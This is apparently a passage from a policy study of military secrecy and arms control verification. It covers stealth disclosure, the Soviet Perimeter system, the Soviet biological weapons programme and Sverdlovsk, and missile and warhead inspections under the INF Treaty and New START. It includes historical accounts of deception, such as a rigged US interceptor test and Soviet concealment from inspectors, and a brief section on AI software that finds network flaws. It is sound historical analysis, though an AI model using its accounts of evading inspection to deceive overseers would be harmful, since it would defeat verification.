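He reports that after the F-117 entered service, the Soviet military increased its air defence budget by 8 per cent a year. He also cites Weinberger's claim that America's ability to penetrate Soviet airspace had forced Moscow to spend the equivalent of more than $120 billion on air defence. Neither figure shows what the 1988 unveilings achieved. The budget increases followed the deployment of an aircraft that was still officially secret, and Soviet planners may have been reacting to Brown's announcement,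 to leaks or to the other bombers and cruise missiles that the Americans were building. Weinberger gave his figure in January 1987, in a report asking Congress for money, and it covered what the Soviets had already spent to counter American bombers in general.

A better example of wasted spending might be the MiG-25 interceptor and the SA-5 missile. The Soviets developed both at great expense to stop fast, high-flying American aircraft, most of which never entered service. The bombers that the United States did deploy were meant to fly in low, and neither weapon was well suited to stopping them. The Americans had not planned this outcome, so it shows that disclosure can lead a rival to waste money, but not that a government can bring this about on purpose.

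The United States deliberately tried to make the Soviet Union overestimate its missile defences. In 1983 and 1984 it ran a series of tests in which an interceptor was supposed to hit an incoming missile. The directors planned to blow up the target if the interceptor came close, so that Soviet observers would think it had hit. On the first three attempts, the interceptor missed by too much for the trick to work. For the fourth, they left out the explosives but illuminated the target to make it easier to find, and the interceptor hit it. The Pentagon later gave up the deception, partly because the Soviets would have doubted American technology in general if they had discovered it. The deception also misled Congress, which was funding the programme.

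### The Perimeter system

The Soviet Union kept its Perimeter system secret, although the system seems to have been much better suited to disclosure. Perimeter went on duty in 1985 and was meant to guarantee retaliation even if a nuclear strike killed the Soviet leaders. The leaders would activate it in a crisis. If sensors then detected nuclear explosions on Soviet territory and contact with the high command had failed, a few officers in a deep bunker could launch rockets that would fly across the country and broadcast firing orders to the surviving nuclear missiles.

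An American president who knew about Perimeter would have had less reason to think killing the Soviet leaders could prevent retaliation. But the Soviet government did not announce it, and the public learned of it only in 1993, when the American analyst Bruce Blair described it in the *New York Times*. Mahnken compares this with the 1964 film *Dr. Strangelove*, in which a Soviet doomsday machine fails to prevent a nuclear attack because the Soviets have not yet told anyone about it.

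Keeping Perimeter secret gave the Soviet Union little military advantage. The Americans might have tried to destroy the bunker or jam the rockets' signals, but they could not have disabled the system by correcting a fault in their own forces. Former Soviet officers have offered one explanation for the secrecy, which is that Perimeter was partly meant to reassure Soviet leaders. A leader who trusted it could wait to see whether a warning of attack was false instead of launching at once. That would have made an accidental war less likely whether or not the Americans knew about the system. Even so, disclosure would probably have added some deterrence with little downside.

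### A worked example

The choice between concealing and revealing can be written as a simple calculation. Let *p* be the chance of war if the state hides the weapon and *q* the chance if it reveals it. Let *C* be the cost of a war in which the weapon works as planned, and *L* the extra cost if the enemy has prepared for it. Then:

Value of revealing = (*p* − *q*) × *C* − *q* × *L*

Revealing a hidden weapon increases the chance of deterring war. It also makes the weapon less effective in wartime, but that loss matters only if war happens anyway.

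Suppose, for illustration, that revealing a weapon lowers the chance of war from 5 to 4 per cent, and that the state would lose 1,000 units in a war. The added deterrence is worth 10 units (1 per cent of 1,000). If the enemy's preparations would increase the loss in a war by 100 units, the expected added loss is 4 units (4 per cent of 100), and revealing the weapon gains the state 6 units overall. If they would increase it by 400 units, the expected added loss is 16 units, and the state is 6 units worse off. The state breaks even if they would increase it by 250 units.

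Green and Long's conditions are mostly about *L*, which is small if the state has other weapons that do the same job or if the enemy cannot respond effectively. But a quick response weakens deterrence, because the enemy soon has nothing to fear. Suppose the enemy repairs the weakness so fast that revealing the weapon lowers the chance of war only to 4.9 per cent. The benefit is then worth 1 unit, and with an extra loss of 400 if war occurs, the expected loss is 19.6.

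The calculation can overstate the value of hiding. Spies may already have told the enemy about the weapon, as Walker did with submarine tracking. Holmes notes that secrecy also makes weapons less effective, because crews cannot practise with them under realistic conditions. France developed an early machine gun in such secrecy in the 1860s that its army had little chance to learn to use it, and the gun made almost no difference in the war with Prussia in 1870. Green and Long quote a wargamer who similarly called secret capabilities in American war games "magic pixie dust", because players had to trust that they worked without learning what they were.

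Scholars disagree about how much revealing a weapon in a crisis lowers the chance of war. In *Competition in the Shadow of Technology*, Jensen (2024) uses a mathematical model of bargaining to identify three situations in which doing so could help. A state might reveal a weapon as a substitute for direct military pressure, to restrain a rival willing to run high risks, or to show that it is stronger than it looks when it is doing badly in a smaller war elsewhere. In each case, the rival revises its estimate of its chances in a war and becomes more likely to back down.

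Green and Long could still object that the rival will repair its weakness and come back. Mahnken also doubts that a new weapon will override the political pressures that drive a crisis. Their view seems more convincing for capabilities that an enemy can counter in months. If countering one takes a decade, as American analysts expected with stealth, the state has much longer to benefit from the rival's retreat.

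### Copying as well as countering

The theory is mainly about whether an enemy can counter a capability, but an enemy might also copy it, as might countries outside the original rivalry. *Correspondence* (Allison, Herzog and colleagues, 2020), an exchange between David Allison and Stephen Herzog and the two scholars who proposed the theory, discusses this risk, known as technological diffusion. Diffusion would add to the calculation above a harm that the state might suffer even without a war, and that could continue long after the original rivalry ended.

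Mahnken's history of the B-1 partly supports this worry. The United States developed the bomber openly, and it influenced the design of the Soviet Tu-160, but the Soviets still needed an aircraft industry to build their version. A technique that exploits a flaw in one country's equipment may also be useless to a copier whose enemies' equipment lacks that flaw. Diffusion is therefore a serious objection for some capabilities and a minor one for others. The theory can accommodate this objection, since Long told International Security that he did not consider uniqueness and the adversary's response an exhaustive list.

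### Applying the theory to AI software

Green and Long's theory applies to AI that exploits specific enemy weaknesses, above all software for breaking into computer networks. Much military AI is not clandestine in their sense. For example, a program that plans supply routes faster than human staff can would still work after the enemy learned of it, so its owner could reveal it as freely as a new tank.

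Such software may be less unusual than it seems. A government whose AI model had found a hundred flaws in an enemy's networks could reveal one and keep the rest secret. But if no other model could find them, the government would be wary of revealing anything that helped the enemy understand or imitate the model.

The enemy's ability to respond is a stronger reason for secrecy. Long contrasts the Soviet submarine force, which took years and a great deal of money to redesign, with a software flaw that engineers might fix by changing a few lines of code. He thinks tools for entering networks with no outside connection could be unusually valuable and easy to counter, which would give states a strong reason to hide them. Flaws in old weapons or power stations might be safer to reveal because their owners update them slowly.

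The software is also difficult to demonstrate. The Air Force could display the B-2 without explaining how it worked. But a government that breaks into its own test network proves little about the enemy's network, and the rigged missile defence test gives rivals a reason to distrust staged successes. Breaking into the enemy's real network shows the enemy where to look for the flaw. A government that wanted to deter a rival's AI project by threatening to sabotage it would face the same difficulty.

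Copying is a greater danger with AI than with bombers. A state that steals a trained AI model needs only enough computers to run it, whereas a state with photographs of a B-2 would still have needed factories to build one. If a government announces that its model can break into well-defended networks, foreign intelligence services learn which model to steal.

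## The Soviet biological weapons programme, 1972–1992

On 10 April 1972, the Soviet Union signed the Biological Weapons Convention, which bans developing, producing and stockpiling biological weapons. Only months earlier, the Communist Party's Central Committee had approved a massive expansion of a germ weapons programme that dated from 1928. After signing, the Soviet Union could no longer freely announce its biological weapons the way the United States could announce its stealth aircraft, which no treaty banned. Leitenberg (2014), in *The Biological Weapons Program of the Soviet Union*, written for the US Congress, attributes the programme's survival to "decades of deception and blatant lying".

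The convention's lack of inspectors made deception easier. Britain, which proposed the treaty, had included on-site verification in its draft, but the United States and the Soviet Union removed that provision and a ban on research. A government that suspected another of cheating could consult that government or complain to the UN Security Council, where the Soviet Union had a veto. The Soviet Union was also one of the treaty's three depositaries, the governments that keep the official text and the list of members.

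### The military institutes and Biopreparat

The 15th Directorate of the Soviet General Staff ran the military side of the programme. CISSM (2013), a security studies centre at the University of Maryland, describes the directorate as a small group. Leitenberg counts 40 to 50 facilities, plus a large test site on an island in the Aral Sea. The facilities were divided among the ministries of Defence, Agriculture and Health and an organisation called Biopreparat.

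The Defence Ministry's institutes were older and closed to outsiders. Biopreparat, founded in 1973, was officially a civilian body that made vaccines and medicines, but it took orders from the 15th Directorate. Much of its civilian work was genuine. According to the Federation of American Scientists, the staff at its forty or so sites split about evenly between developing new weapons and working on cures and antidotes. This made Biopreparat a better cover than a sham company, because a visitor to the right building would have found people making real medicine. The programme also had at least seven reserve factories, which would start producing weapons only if a major war was approaching, so an inspector who searched one in peacetime might have found no weapons.

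Zilinskas (2016) writes in *The Soviet Biological Weapons Program and Its Legacy in Today's Russia* that the government classified this programme more highly than its nuclear weapons because the biological programme was about to become illegal. Even Biopreparat's managers did not know how the leadership had reached its decisions or planned to use the weapons. Most of the documents are still secret, so historians rely heavily on interviews with people who saw only part of the programme.

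Estimates of the programme's size vary. The Federation of American Scientists estimates that 25,000 to 32,000 people worked in a network of 20 to 30 institutions, and about 10,000 more in Defence Ministry laboratories. Ken Alibek, a former deputy director of Biopreparat, later put the total at about 60,000. The estimates probably differ partly because they count different people. An estimate may cover Biopreparat alone or add the ministries, and it may include or omit guards, technicians and the many employees who worked only on medicines. Nobody outside Russia has the staff records needed to establish the true number.

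### What Western governments missed

By the mid-1980s, British and American intelligence had collected a good deal of evidence that the Soviet Union was breaking the treaty, and the Reagan administration said so publicly. But Western governments badly underestimated the programme's scale. Soviet officials had still managed to hide its capability, despite partly failing to hide its existence.

Western governments underestimated the programme partly because the technology was dual-use, and analysts could not tell a vaccine plant from a weapons plant in satellite images. Few people were looking, either. *Nuclear blindness* (Davis, 1999) describes how Western governments closed intelligence desks, cut budgets and lost their specialists after the United States gave up its own biological weapons in 1969. In 1979 a senior British official still called the threat "nebulous". Davis, who had worked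 on the subject for British defence intelligence, blames a fixation on nuclear weapons. He had a professional interest in saying that governments neglected his field, but their underestimate of the Soviet programme supports the claim.

The Reagan administration also weakened its case by accusing Soviet allies of spraying a poison called "yellow rain" in Southeast Asia. Independent scientists concluded that the samples were bee droppings, which gave sceptics good reason to doubt the administration's other claims about Soviet germ weapons, some of which were true.

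### The Sverdlovsk outbreak

In April and May 1979, dozens of people died of anthrax in Sverdlovsk, a city of 1.2 million about 1,400 kilometres east of Moscow. A military microbiology facility called Compound 19 stood in the south of the city. According to Scientific American's *Time to Worry about Anthrax Again*, the military did not tell even the local health authorities what the disease was, although that knowledge might have helped them save more lives. The first recorded patient fell ill on 4 April, and doctors did not have laboratory confirmation of anthrax until 11 April.

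The news reached the West that October through a Russian émigré newspaper in Frankfurt, which estimated that thousands had died. Wampler and Blanton (2001), in *U.S. Intelligence on the Deadliest Modern Outbreak*, recount how American analysts then went back to satellite images and intercepted signals from the spring. They found possible signs of an accident that nobody had known to look for at the time, such as roadblocks and decontamination trucks around Compound 19.

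The Soviet government said that people had eaten meat from infected animals. This cover story was plausible because anthrax was common in the region's livestock, and animals south of the city had died of it that spring.

American agencies rejected the story. They agreed in the Weapon and Space Systems Intelligence Committee's *Intelligence Community Assessment of Disease Outbreak in Sverdlovsk*, of March 1980, that an accident at the facility had caused the outbreak. All but the State Department saw a "high probability" that the facility still had an active weapons programme. The State Department accepted that weapons stocks were involved but saw too little evidence that the facility was producing them at the time.

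The CIA asked Matthew Meselson, a Harvard biologist who had long campaigned against biological weapons, to review the evidence. He doubted the agency's mostly second-hand sources, and an American professor who had been living in Sverdlovsk told him he had noticed nothing unusual. In 1988 Meselson arranged for Soviet doctors to present their account in the United States. They reported 96 cases, including 64 deaths, and attributed them all to infected meat. Meselson called this explanation "completely plausible" and defended it before a Senate committee the following year.

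Meselson could investigate the 1979 anthrax outbreak in Sverdlovsk on site only after the Soviet Union had collapsed. In May 1992 Boris Yeltsin, who was now Russia's president and had been the Communist Party chief in Sverdlovsk in 1979, said the KGB had admitted that military work caused the outbreak. Meselson's team went to the city that June and again in August 1993. The KGB had confiscated the hospital records, but local pathologists had kept notes and tissue from their autopsies. *New Evidence on the 1979 Soviet Anthrax Epidemic* (Meselson, 1993) reported that this material showed the victims had breathed in the spores.

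The team next had to find out where the victims had been at the time. It had a list of 68 dead that the Russian government had drawn up, partly from KGB records, to compensate their families. The team checked the list against gravestones and autopsy notes, and interviewed survivors and victims' relatives and friends. *The Sverdlovsk Anthrax Outbreak of 1979* (Meselson, Guillemin and colleagues, 1994) tabulates 77 patients, of whom 66 had died. The team knew where 66 of the 77 patients lived and worked, and mapped where each had probably spent the daytime in the first week of April. Sixty of these locations were in a narrow zone about four kilometres long, running from Compound 19 to the southern edge of the city. Livestock had died in six villages along the same line, up to 50 kilometres away.

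Meselson and colleagues concluded that the anthrax had escaped from Compound 19 on Monday 2 April. They inferred the date from five army reservists who lived and worked outside the zone but had attended classes inside it from that day. Airport weather records showed that the wind blew along the zone for most of that day and hardly ever for the rest of the month.

This was strong evidence because bad meat would not have selectively infected people who were downwind of a military laboratory on one Monday. It also showed that the Soviet doctors' death toll had been nearly right, although their explanation was false. The émigré newspaper had named the right place but was far off on the death toll. American analysts had cited the almost exclusive use of soldiers to handle the outbreak as a sign of a weapons accident, but the team found that soldiers had hardly taken part in the medical response.

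The treaty lets states keep small quantities of biological agents for protective purposes such as testing vaccines, so proof of a leak did not prove that the Soviet Union had broken it. Meselson and colleagues estimated that less than a gram had escaped, while American specialists thought the amount was pounds, far too much for defensive research. Even a small leak would not have ruled out a violation, because it could have come from a large factory. Alibek said that Compound 19 had produced anthrax on an industrial scale, and other former insiders blamed the leak on a filter that maintenance staff had failed to replace. After the accident, the Soviet military moved production to Kazakhstan and continued it there.

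### Pasechnik, Alibek and the first visits

Vladimir Pasechnik, who directed a Biopreparat institute in Leningrad, defected to Britain in October 1989 and described the programme. His account persuaded British and American leaders to act on what their analysts had suspected for years. In March 1990 their governments formally asked Moscow to end the programme, and according to Leitenberg they pressed Mikhail Gorbachev and his foreign minister as many as fifteen times over the next year or so.

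Gorbachev denied that the programme existed. Politburo documents show that he knew about it, although military officials also habitually lied to him and his colleagues. The leadership discussed the programme as early as November 1986, when one proposal was to destroy the stockpiles but keep everything else. Gorbachev had pushed other arms agreements through despite military opposition. By 1990, however, he was losing his hold on power and relying on hard-liners, so he was poorly placed to confront the generals.

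Gorbachev invited British and American experts to visit, and in January 1991 they went to four Biopreparat institutes that Pasechnik had described. The two sides had spent months negotiating the terms, which gave the Soviet hosts time to clean up and prepare cover stories. At one institute, officials used quarantine rules to keep the visitors out of certain laboratories. At another, technical staff admitted to working on smallpox, but senior officials contradicted them. The visitors left convinced that the institutes had worked on weapons, though they had found none.

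A Soviet team that included Alibek visited four American sites in return that December. They saw abandoned bunkers and derelict equipment from before 1969, and their government claimed that the United States was keeping its programme in reserve. Alibek later wrote that the trip convinced him the Americans had no programme. He moved to the United States in 1992 and confirmed that the Soviets had deceived their visitors in January 1991. He also knew much more than Pasechnik about Biopreparat as a whole.

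### The Trilateral Process

Yeltsin admitted in early 1992 that the Soviet Union had run an offensive programme and promised to abolish it, but he left the officials who had run it in their jobs. When more defectors reported that work was continuing, Britain and the United States demanded a formal agreement, and the three governments issued a joint statement in Moscow in September. Russia said it had ended offensive research, closed its test site and cut the staff of its military biological programmes by half, according to a State Department statement reproduced by the Federation of American Scientists.

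The arrangement, known as the Trilateral Process, allowed visits to non-military sites at very short notice. Visits to military sites were to follow on a reciprocal basis. Experts would also check sites for equipment or "excess capacity inconsistent with their stated purpose", according to the joint statement. This was a sensible approach to dual use. A vaccine plant is legal, but one that is built to survive bombing and has far more capacity than its customers need requires an explanation.

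Inspectors visited two sites in October 1993 and two more in January 1994. Hansard (1999), the record of the British Parliament, confirms these dates. Three of the four sites had large production halls in reinforced buildings, chambers for testing airborne germs and space for filling weapons. An earlier answer in Hansard (1994) gives the number of sites as five, probably because it includes Pasechnik's old institute, where British and American officials attended a Russian inquiry in November 1992.

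But the Russians limited what inspectors could see. They restricted sampling, kept each visit to a few days and defined a site by its legal owner, so inspectors could not cross to a suspicious building next door if it had a different owner. Russia would open such a building only if the inspectors gave up another site on their list. Inspectors never entered the Defence Ministry's institutes, which were the most important part of the programme.

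Reciprocal inspections caused trouble in the United States. In February 1994 Russian inspectors visited two plants belonging to the drug company Pfizer, which feared for its commercial secrets and agreed only after Vice-President Al Gore intervened. The companies faced the transparency–security trade-off even though they had no weapons to hide. Their hostility later helped lead America to reject inspections under the convention.

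The three governments held their last technical talks in October 1994. Russia had given an account of its past programme that the other two found inadequate, and they could not agree on access to military sites. Leitenberg blames the Russian negotiators for wrecking the process and Yeltsin for losing interest. He seems right about the main cause, although the last step was a letter from the Russian foreign minister in April 1996 that the Americans never answered. The US government wanted Russian cooperation on other matters, and the public could not press for results because it did not know what the talks had produced. A British minister told Parliament that the agreement allowed the governments to exchange information only in confidence (Hansard, 1994).

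Foreign funding gave outsiders more access to the institutes than the agreement did. Biopreparat and the Agriculture Ministry's institutes needed work after the Soviet collapse, and American and European programmes paid to convert them to civilian use. Leitenberg credits this aid with giving foreigners regular access and assurance that the institutes were doing legitimate work. The Defence Ministry's three main biological institutes stayed closed to foreigners, and Western governments still accuse Russia of violating the convention.

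### Did Soviet leaders think the Americans were cheating?

All the Soviet weapons scientists Leitenberg and Zilinskas interviewed had heard in KGB briefings that the United States was still making biological weapons. Some found this crude. Zilinskas thinks senior intelligence officials must have known the claim was false but did not necessarily tell the people below them.

From 1965 the FBI and the Army fed Soviet intelligence false information about American chemical and biological research. After November 1969 a double agent falsely told the Soviets that the biological programme was continuing in secret. The White House and the CIA did not learn of the operation until early 1971, and it had stopped by the middle of that year. A 2012 history by Leitenberg and Zilinskas, quoted in the Bangor Daily News article *book details soviet plans for germ warfare* (2012), suggests that the false information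 may have led to a large expansion of Soviet work on anthrax.

Leitenberg told Congress two years later that the operation had not affected the Soviet decision to violate the treaty. These claims are compatible, since false reports could have increased work on one weapon in a programme that Moscow wanted anyway. His evidence includes Central Committee papers that never mention the American stories, but they date from 1986 to 1992 and so are weak evidence about a decision made in 1971. His interviews with officials and scientists are stronger evidence, as is the fact that Soviet intelligence never located a secret American programme in two decades.

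American openness did little to change Soviet minds. The Soviet health minister visited former American weapons laboratories in August 1972, while the US government was converting them to cancer research, and complained that the tour was superficial. Even if a government shows that a particular building is harmless, it can hardly prove that it has no weapons laboratories elsewhere.

The programme's supporters at home included Yuri Ovchinnikov, a biochemist who advised the Politburo and wanted money to help Soviet genetics catch up. The field had fallen far behind after Stalin and Khrushchev backed Trofim Lysenko, an agronomist who rejected the science of heredity. He reportedly said that nobody would pay for ten new drugs, but "offer one weapon and you'll get full support". Zilinskas believes Ovchinnikov warned the leadership that the Americans would use genetic engineering to make weapons.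 The prediction was wrong, but few people outside the programme knew enough to challenge it, and the Politburo under Leonid Brezhnev generally left such questions to the military.

### A weapon that could not deter

In 1938 the Soviet defence chief, Kliment Voroshilov, tried to deter enemies by warning publicly that his country was "fully prepared" to use gas and germ weapons against any enemy that used them first. After 1972 no Soviet leader could repeat that warning without admitting a breach of the Biological Weapons Convention. Zilinskas notes that by keeping the weapons secret, the Soviet Union gave up whatever deterrent value they had in return for surprise.

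Biological weapons fit Green and Long's idea of a clandestine capability fairly well, since an enemy who knows which germs to expect can prepare vaccines and treatments. But surprise helps only a state that means to use its weapons, and it is not clear when the Soviet Union would have used these. Zilinskas suggests that the General Staff may have wanted the weapons either to infect American survivors of a nuclear war, so that the Soviet Union would recover first, or to offset China's much larger population. His account rests partly on the guesses of scientists who had not seen the plans. Leitenberg found that the aircraft meant to deliver the weapons could not reach the continental United States, apart from Alaska, and found no evidence for reports of an intercontinental missile armed with germs. The likely targets were therefore Europe and China, which Soviet nuclear weapons already threatened.

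## Inspection of nuclear missiles, 1963–2026

In July 1988, while the Soviet Union was still hiding its biological weapons, it let American inspectors move in beside one of its missile factories and check what came out. This was two and a half years before any foreign expert entered a Biopreparat institute to look for weapons. Verification between enemies has never worked better than it did for nuclear missiles, although the two governments argued about inspections for decades before agreeing to any.

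### Three inspections or seven

In early 1963 the United States and the Soviet Union were discussing a ban on all nuclear tests. Seismometers could not always tell an underground explosion from an earthquake, so the Americans wanted inspectors to visit the sites of suspicious tremors. The Soviets saw such visits as an opportunity for espionage. Khrushchev offered three a year and the Americans asked for seven (Daley 2026, *Proving the Negative*). Khrushchev believed that an American negotiator had already told Soviet diplomats that about three would be enough.

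The two sides also disagreed about inspection procedures and treaty language, so the number of inspections was not the only reason the talks failed. The treaty they signed that August banned tests in the atmosphere, in space and under water, but not underground tests, the only kind that needed inspectors.

According to Daley, neither number came from a seismologist. Science could not have settled the matter, as a rough calculation shows. Suppose instruments recorded 70 ambiguous tremors in a year and inspectors chose among them at random. If one tremor was a bomb, three inspections would have a 4 per cent chance of finding it and seven would have a 10 per cent chance. If ten were bombs, the chances of finding at least one would be 37 and 68 per cent. A government that feared a single secret test should therefore have rejected both numbers, while one that feared a long series might have accepted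 either. Real inspectors would have done better, because intelligence would have guided their choices.

Nancy Gallagher, who wrote a history of the politics of nuclear verification, argues that what counts as "adequate" verification is a political choice. In Daley's summary of her work, instruments limit what anyone can plausibly claim, but politicians decide how much of the remaining risk to accept. One example is cavity decoupling, a real technique for muffling an explosion by setting it off in a large underground cavity. Opponents of a test ban assumed that this would be easy and treated any chance of evasion as disqualifying, while supporters stressed how hard it would be to dig the cavity and hide the work.

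Better science can still reduce what is in dispute. From 1976 the Group of Scientific Experts, which brought together seismologists from both Cold War blocs and neutral countries, met in Geneva to design and test a worldwide exchange of seismic data. It worked for two decades, mostly without a test ban in prospect, and negotiators built its ideas into the monitoring network of the 1996 Comprehensive Nuclear-Test-Ban Treaty. That network has detected all six North Korean nuclear tests, including the first, which was under a kiloton. Yet the treaty has never entered into force, partly because the United States and China have not ratified it, so nobody can use its provisions for on-site inspection. This rather supports Gallagher, since much better instruments did not produce the political decision to ratify.

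### The INF Treaty, step by step

In November 1981 President Reagan proposed eliminating the whole class of missiles later covered by the Intermediate-Range Nuclear Forces (INF) Treaty. Few people expected Moscow to accept. Perkovich writes in *No Losers* that Richard Perle, a Pentagon official, had persuaded Reagan to make the proposal, partly because a hawkish administration had to look interested in arms control to get money for new weapons from Congress. Mikhail Gorbachev agreed to the proposal six years later.

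Relations were still tense, and the Americans were accusing the Soviets of breaking earlier agreements. *Reconsidering Arms Control Orthodoxy* (Egel and Vaynman, 2021) attributes part of the change to a new Soviet view of secrecy. Earlier leaders had feared that inspectors would help the Americans plan attacks, and that openness would make Soviet citizens doubt their system. By the mid-1980s the leadership thought it needed less secrecy around its military sites.

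Reagan and Gorbachev signed the treaty on 8 December 1987. It banned all ground-launched ballistic and cruise missiles with ranges between 500 and 5,500 kilometres, whether nuclear or conventional. Like the ban on national uranium plants in the Acheson–Lilienthal plan, this total ban was simpler to inspect than a ceiling would have been.

Verification started with an exchange of data. Each government listed its missiles and launchers, with their locations and dimensions, and supplied photographs and site diagrams. It updated the figures every six months. In the summer of 1988, inspectors checked the lists in baseline inspections, visiting the declared sites to count what was there.

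Short-notice inspections followed, up to 20 a year at first. A team gave at least 16 hours' notice of its arrival but named the site only after it had landed. The hosts then had one hour to stop moving missiles out of the site and nine hours to get the inspectors there, which was probably too little time for a base commander to hide a missile longer than a bus.

Inspectors could visit only declared sites, however. The Americans had proposed inspecting suspicious sites anywhere, but they backed away in August 1987, when the Soviets seemed willing to agree. American intelligence agencies and defence companies did not want Soviet inspectors on their premises.

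Inspectors also watched the other side destroy its missiles by burning, crushing or blowing them up, or in some cases by launching them. By the deadline in 1991 the two countries had destroyed 2,692 missiles, 1,846 of them Soviet and 846 American. They could first remove the nuclear device and the guidance system from each missile, so the treaty required them to destroy missiles and launchers but not warheads.

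Finally, each side could keep up to 30 inspectors permanently at the gates of one of the other's factories. The Americans monitored a plant in Votkinsk, west of the Urals, and the Soviets monitored one in Magna, Utah, that had made rocket motors for the banned Pershing II missile.

### The SS-20 and the SS-25

The Americans chose Votkinsk because the factory there had assembled the SS-20, the main Soviet missile that the treaty banned, and was still assembling the SS-25, an intercontinental missile that the treaty allowed but whose first stage was, in the treaty's terms, "outwardly similar" to the SS-20's. Both missiles travelled in sealed canisters on large trucks, and an SS-20 would have fitted inside an SS-25's canister. Egel and Vaynman note that the SS-25 was also one of the missiles that Washington considered a breach of an earlier agreement, SALT II. The negotiators looked for ways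 to tell the two missiles apart without first settling that dispute.

Inspectors at the factory gate first checked size and weight. They let through anything too small to hold an SS-20 and measured the rest. The two missiles differed above the first stage, so the Americans installed an X-ray machine called CargoScan to examine part of the second stage through the canister wall. Up to eight times a year, they could also ask the Soviets to open a canister. The Soviets wanted the X-ray to show no more of the missile's design than necessary. In March 1990, while the two sides were still arguing over how to operate the machine, the factory sent out several missiles without a scan, over the Americans' objections. The two sides later agreed on procedures.

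Inspectors faced the same problem at the bases, because the Soviets were moving SS-25s into places that had housed SS-20s. They solved it there by measuring the neutrons coming through the missile's canister, which formed a different pattern for the SS-20's three warheads than for the SS-25's one. In 1989 the two governments jointly measured one missile of each type to obtain reference values. An inspector could later take readings at set points along a closed canister and compare them with those values. The readings could distinguish one warhead from three but were much too crude to reveal how a warhead worked.

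These checks made it very hard to send banned missiles out of Votkinsk disguised as permitted ones, but they could not rule out a hidden stock made earlier. In March 1990 East Germany disclosed that it owned two dozen SS-23s, a missile type the treaty banned. The Soviet Union said it had handed them over before signing the treaty. Inspectors had missed them because they were not at a declared Soviet site.

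The right to inspect under the 1987 Intermediate-Range Nuclear Forces Treaty ended in 2001, after 13 years. Russia later developed a ground-launched cruise missile that the United States said flew further than the treaty's limit of 500 kilometres. American intelligence detected the missile without inspectors, and the United States complained publicly in 2014 and left the treaty in 2019. Perkovich accepts that Russia cheated, but suggests that it may have come to see the treaty as unfair because the military balance had changed since 1987. If so, better inspections would have exposed the violation sooner but would not have removed Russia's reason for it.

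### Why missiles were easy to check

These missiles are large, and factories make them in small numbers to fixed dimensions, so an inspector can learn a good deal by measuring them. Few plants can assemble them, so inspectors at the gate of one plant can watch much of a country's production. The missiles also need special launchers and trained crews, which leave traces at bases. A destroyed missile takes a long time to replace.

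Satellites can also see silos, which are large and fixed. Daley cites the political scientists Jane Vaynman and Tristan Volpe, who contrast silos with dual-use biotechnology, which is deeply embedded in civilian industry. Mobile missiles like the SS-20 did not stay in one place, which is one reason the INF Treaty needed inspectors at gates and bases.

Other weapons have fewer of these features. Perkovich points out that attempts to limit nuclear systems with ranges below 500 kilometres failed partly because nobody could verify whether an aircraft was carrying nuclear or conventional bombs. He thinks states cannot verifiably limit cyber weapons at all. Proposals to borrow INF methods for military AI face a similar difficulty because a trained model has no length or weight.

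Missiles' physical features do not explain when governments agreed to inspections. *What 80 Years of Arms Control Teaches Us About Military AI*, by Wan, Tefera and colleagues, examined 128 arms control agreements from 1817 to 2021 and found that nearly 40 per cent had no oversight of any kind. The 1990s produced 17 agreements with independent verification, and the 2000s produced none. The paper's categories seem generous, because its examples include the SALT agreements, which had no inspectors and which each side monitored with its own satellites. Missiles did not become harder to measure in 2000, so the sudden stop in the 2000s must have been mostly political.

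Wan and colleagues conclude that verification requires mutual trust at a time when both sides feel vulnerable. Egel and Vaynman argue instead that a government only needs to believe that its rival sees some benefit in the deal. The INF Treaty fits their view better, because governments that trusted each other would not have stationed inspectors outside a factory for 13 years.

### Checking a warhead without seeing it

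A nuclear warhead is much harder to verify than the missile that carries it. It fits in a van, and a bunker can hide hundreds. Its owner will not let a rival X-ray it, because the picture could show how to build one. A treaty limiting warheads themselves would need a way to confirm that an object is a warhead without revealing anything else about it.

One way to limit what inspectors see is an information barrier, which encloses a radiation detector and a simple computer in a sealed housing. The detector measures radiation from a closed container, the computer compares the result with agreed thresholds, and the inspector sees only a green or red light. From 1996 to 2002, the United States, Russia and the International Atomic Energy Agency worked on such systems to check whether an object contained plutonium, whether the plutonium was weapons-grade, and whether there was more than an agreed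 minimum.

Both sides have to trust the box that measures the warhead. The inspector worries that the owner has rigged the light that shows the result, and the owner worries that the box is secretly storing data. They can build several identical copies and let the inspector choose one at random to use and another to take home and dismantle. The owner keeps the copy that measured the warhead. Even if the box works perfectly, a plain lump of weapons-grade plutonium could pass the test.

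In 2014 the physicists Alexander Glaser and Robert Goldston and the computer scientist Boaz Barak proposed a stricter check. They borrowed from cryptography the zero-knowledge proof, in which one party convinces another that a statement is true without revealing anything else. Their method compares an object with a reference warhead. Inspectors might take this reference from a deployed missile of their choice, so that the owner cannot supply a fake.

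A bank of detectors counts the neutrons that pass through the object. The owner secretly preloads each detector with some counts. If a genuine warhead lets 300 neutrons reach one detector and the agreed total is 1,000, the owner preloads 700. A genuine warhead brings every detector to about 1,000, so the inspector sees a blank image. A fake that lets 450 neutrons reach that detector brings its total to 1,150, which exposes the fake.

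A cheating owner could preload 550 so that the fake also reached 1,000. To prevent this, the inspector decides which bank of detectors goes with which object. Half the time, the rigged bank will be behind the reference warhead and show 850. The chance of cheating undetected ten times in a row is (1/2)¹⁰, or about one in a thousand.

Researchers demonstrated the principle in 2016 with small metal cubes. No treaty has used it, and it cannot detect warheads that the owner never presents for inspection. Daley adds that a zero-knowledge protocol can limit what inspectors learn, but governments must still decide how much of the remaining risk to accept, so Gallagher's problem would remain even with perfect equipment.

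### New START

Presidents Obama and Medvedev signed New START, which limited long-range nuclear weapons, in 2010. According to Outlook India's *Can Trump Bring China and Russia Together* (2026), each country could deploy 1,550 strategic warheads on no more than 700 missiles and bombers, with a separate limit of 800 on launchers and bombers, including those not deployed. The treaty allowed each side up to 18 inspections a year, and the inspected country could cover its warheads with cloth while inspectors counted them.

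The two governments exchanged detailed data every six months and notified each other when they moved or converted weapons. Every missile had its own identification number. At a missile base, the hosts told the inspectors how many warheads each missile carried, and the inspectors picked one missile to check. The hosts opened its nose and covered the warheads, and the inspectors counted the covered objects. If the hosts said one of the objects was not nuclear, the inspectors could test it with a neutron detector.

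Inspectors checked one missile per visit. If a country had put extra warheads on a tenth of its missiles, ten random checks would have had about a 65 per cent chance of finding at least one of those missiles. Inspections therefore made large-scale cheating risky but could have missed a few extra warheads. The official warhead total was also partly an accounting convention, because the treaty counted each bomber as one warhead however many it could carry.

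Inspections under the New START treaty stopped in 2020 because of the pandemic and never resumed. In August 2022, six months after invading Ukraine, Russia formally barred American inspectors from its bases, and in February 2023 President Putin suspended Russia's participation in the treaty. Russia stopped supplying data but promised to respect its limits. The United States withheld most of its data in return.

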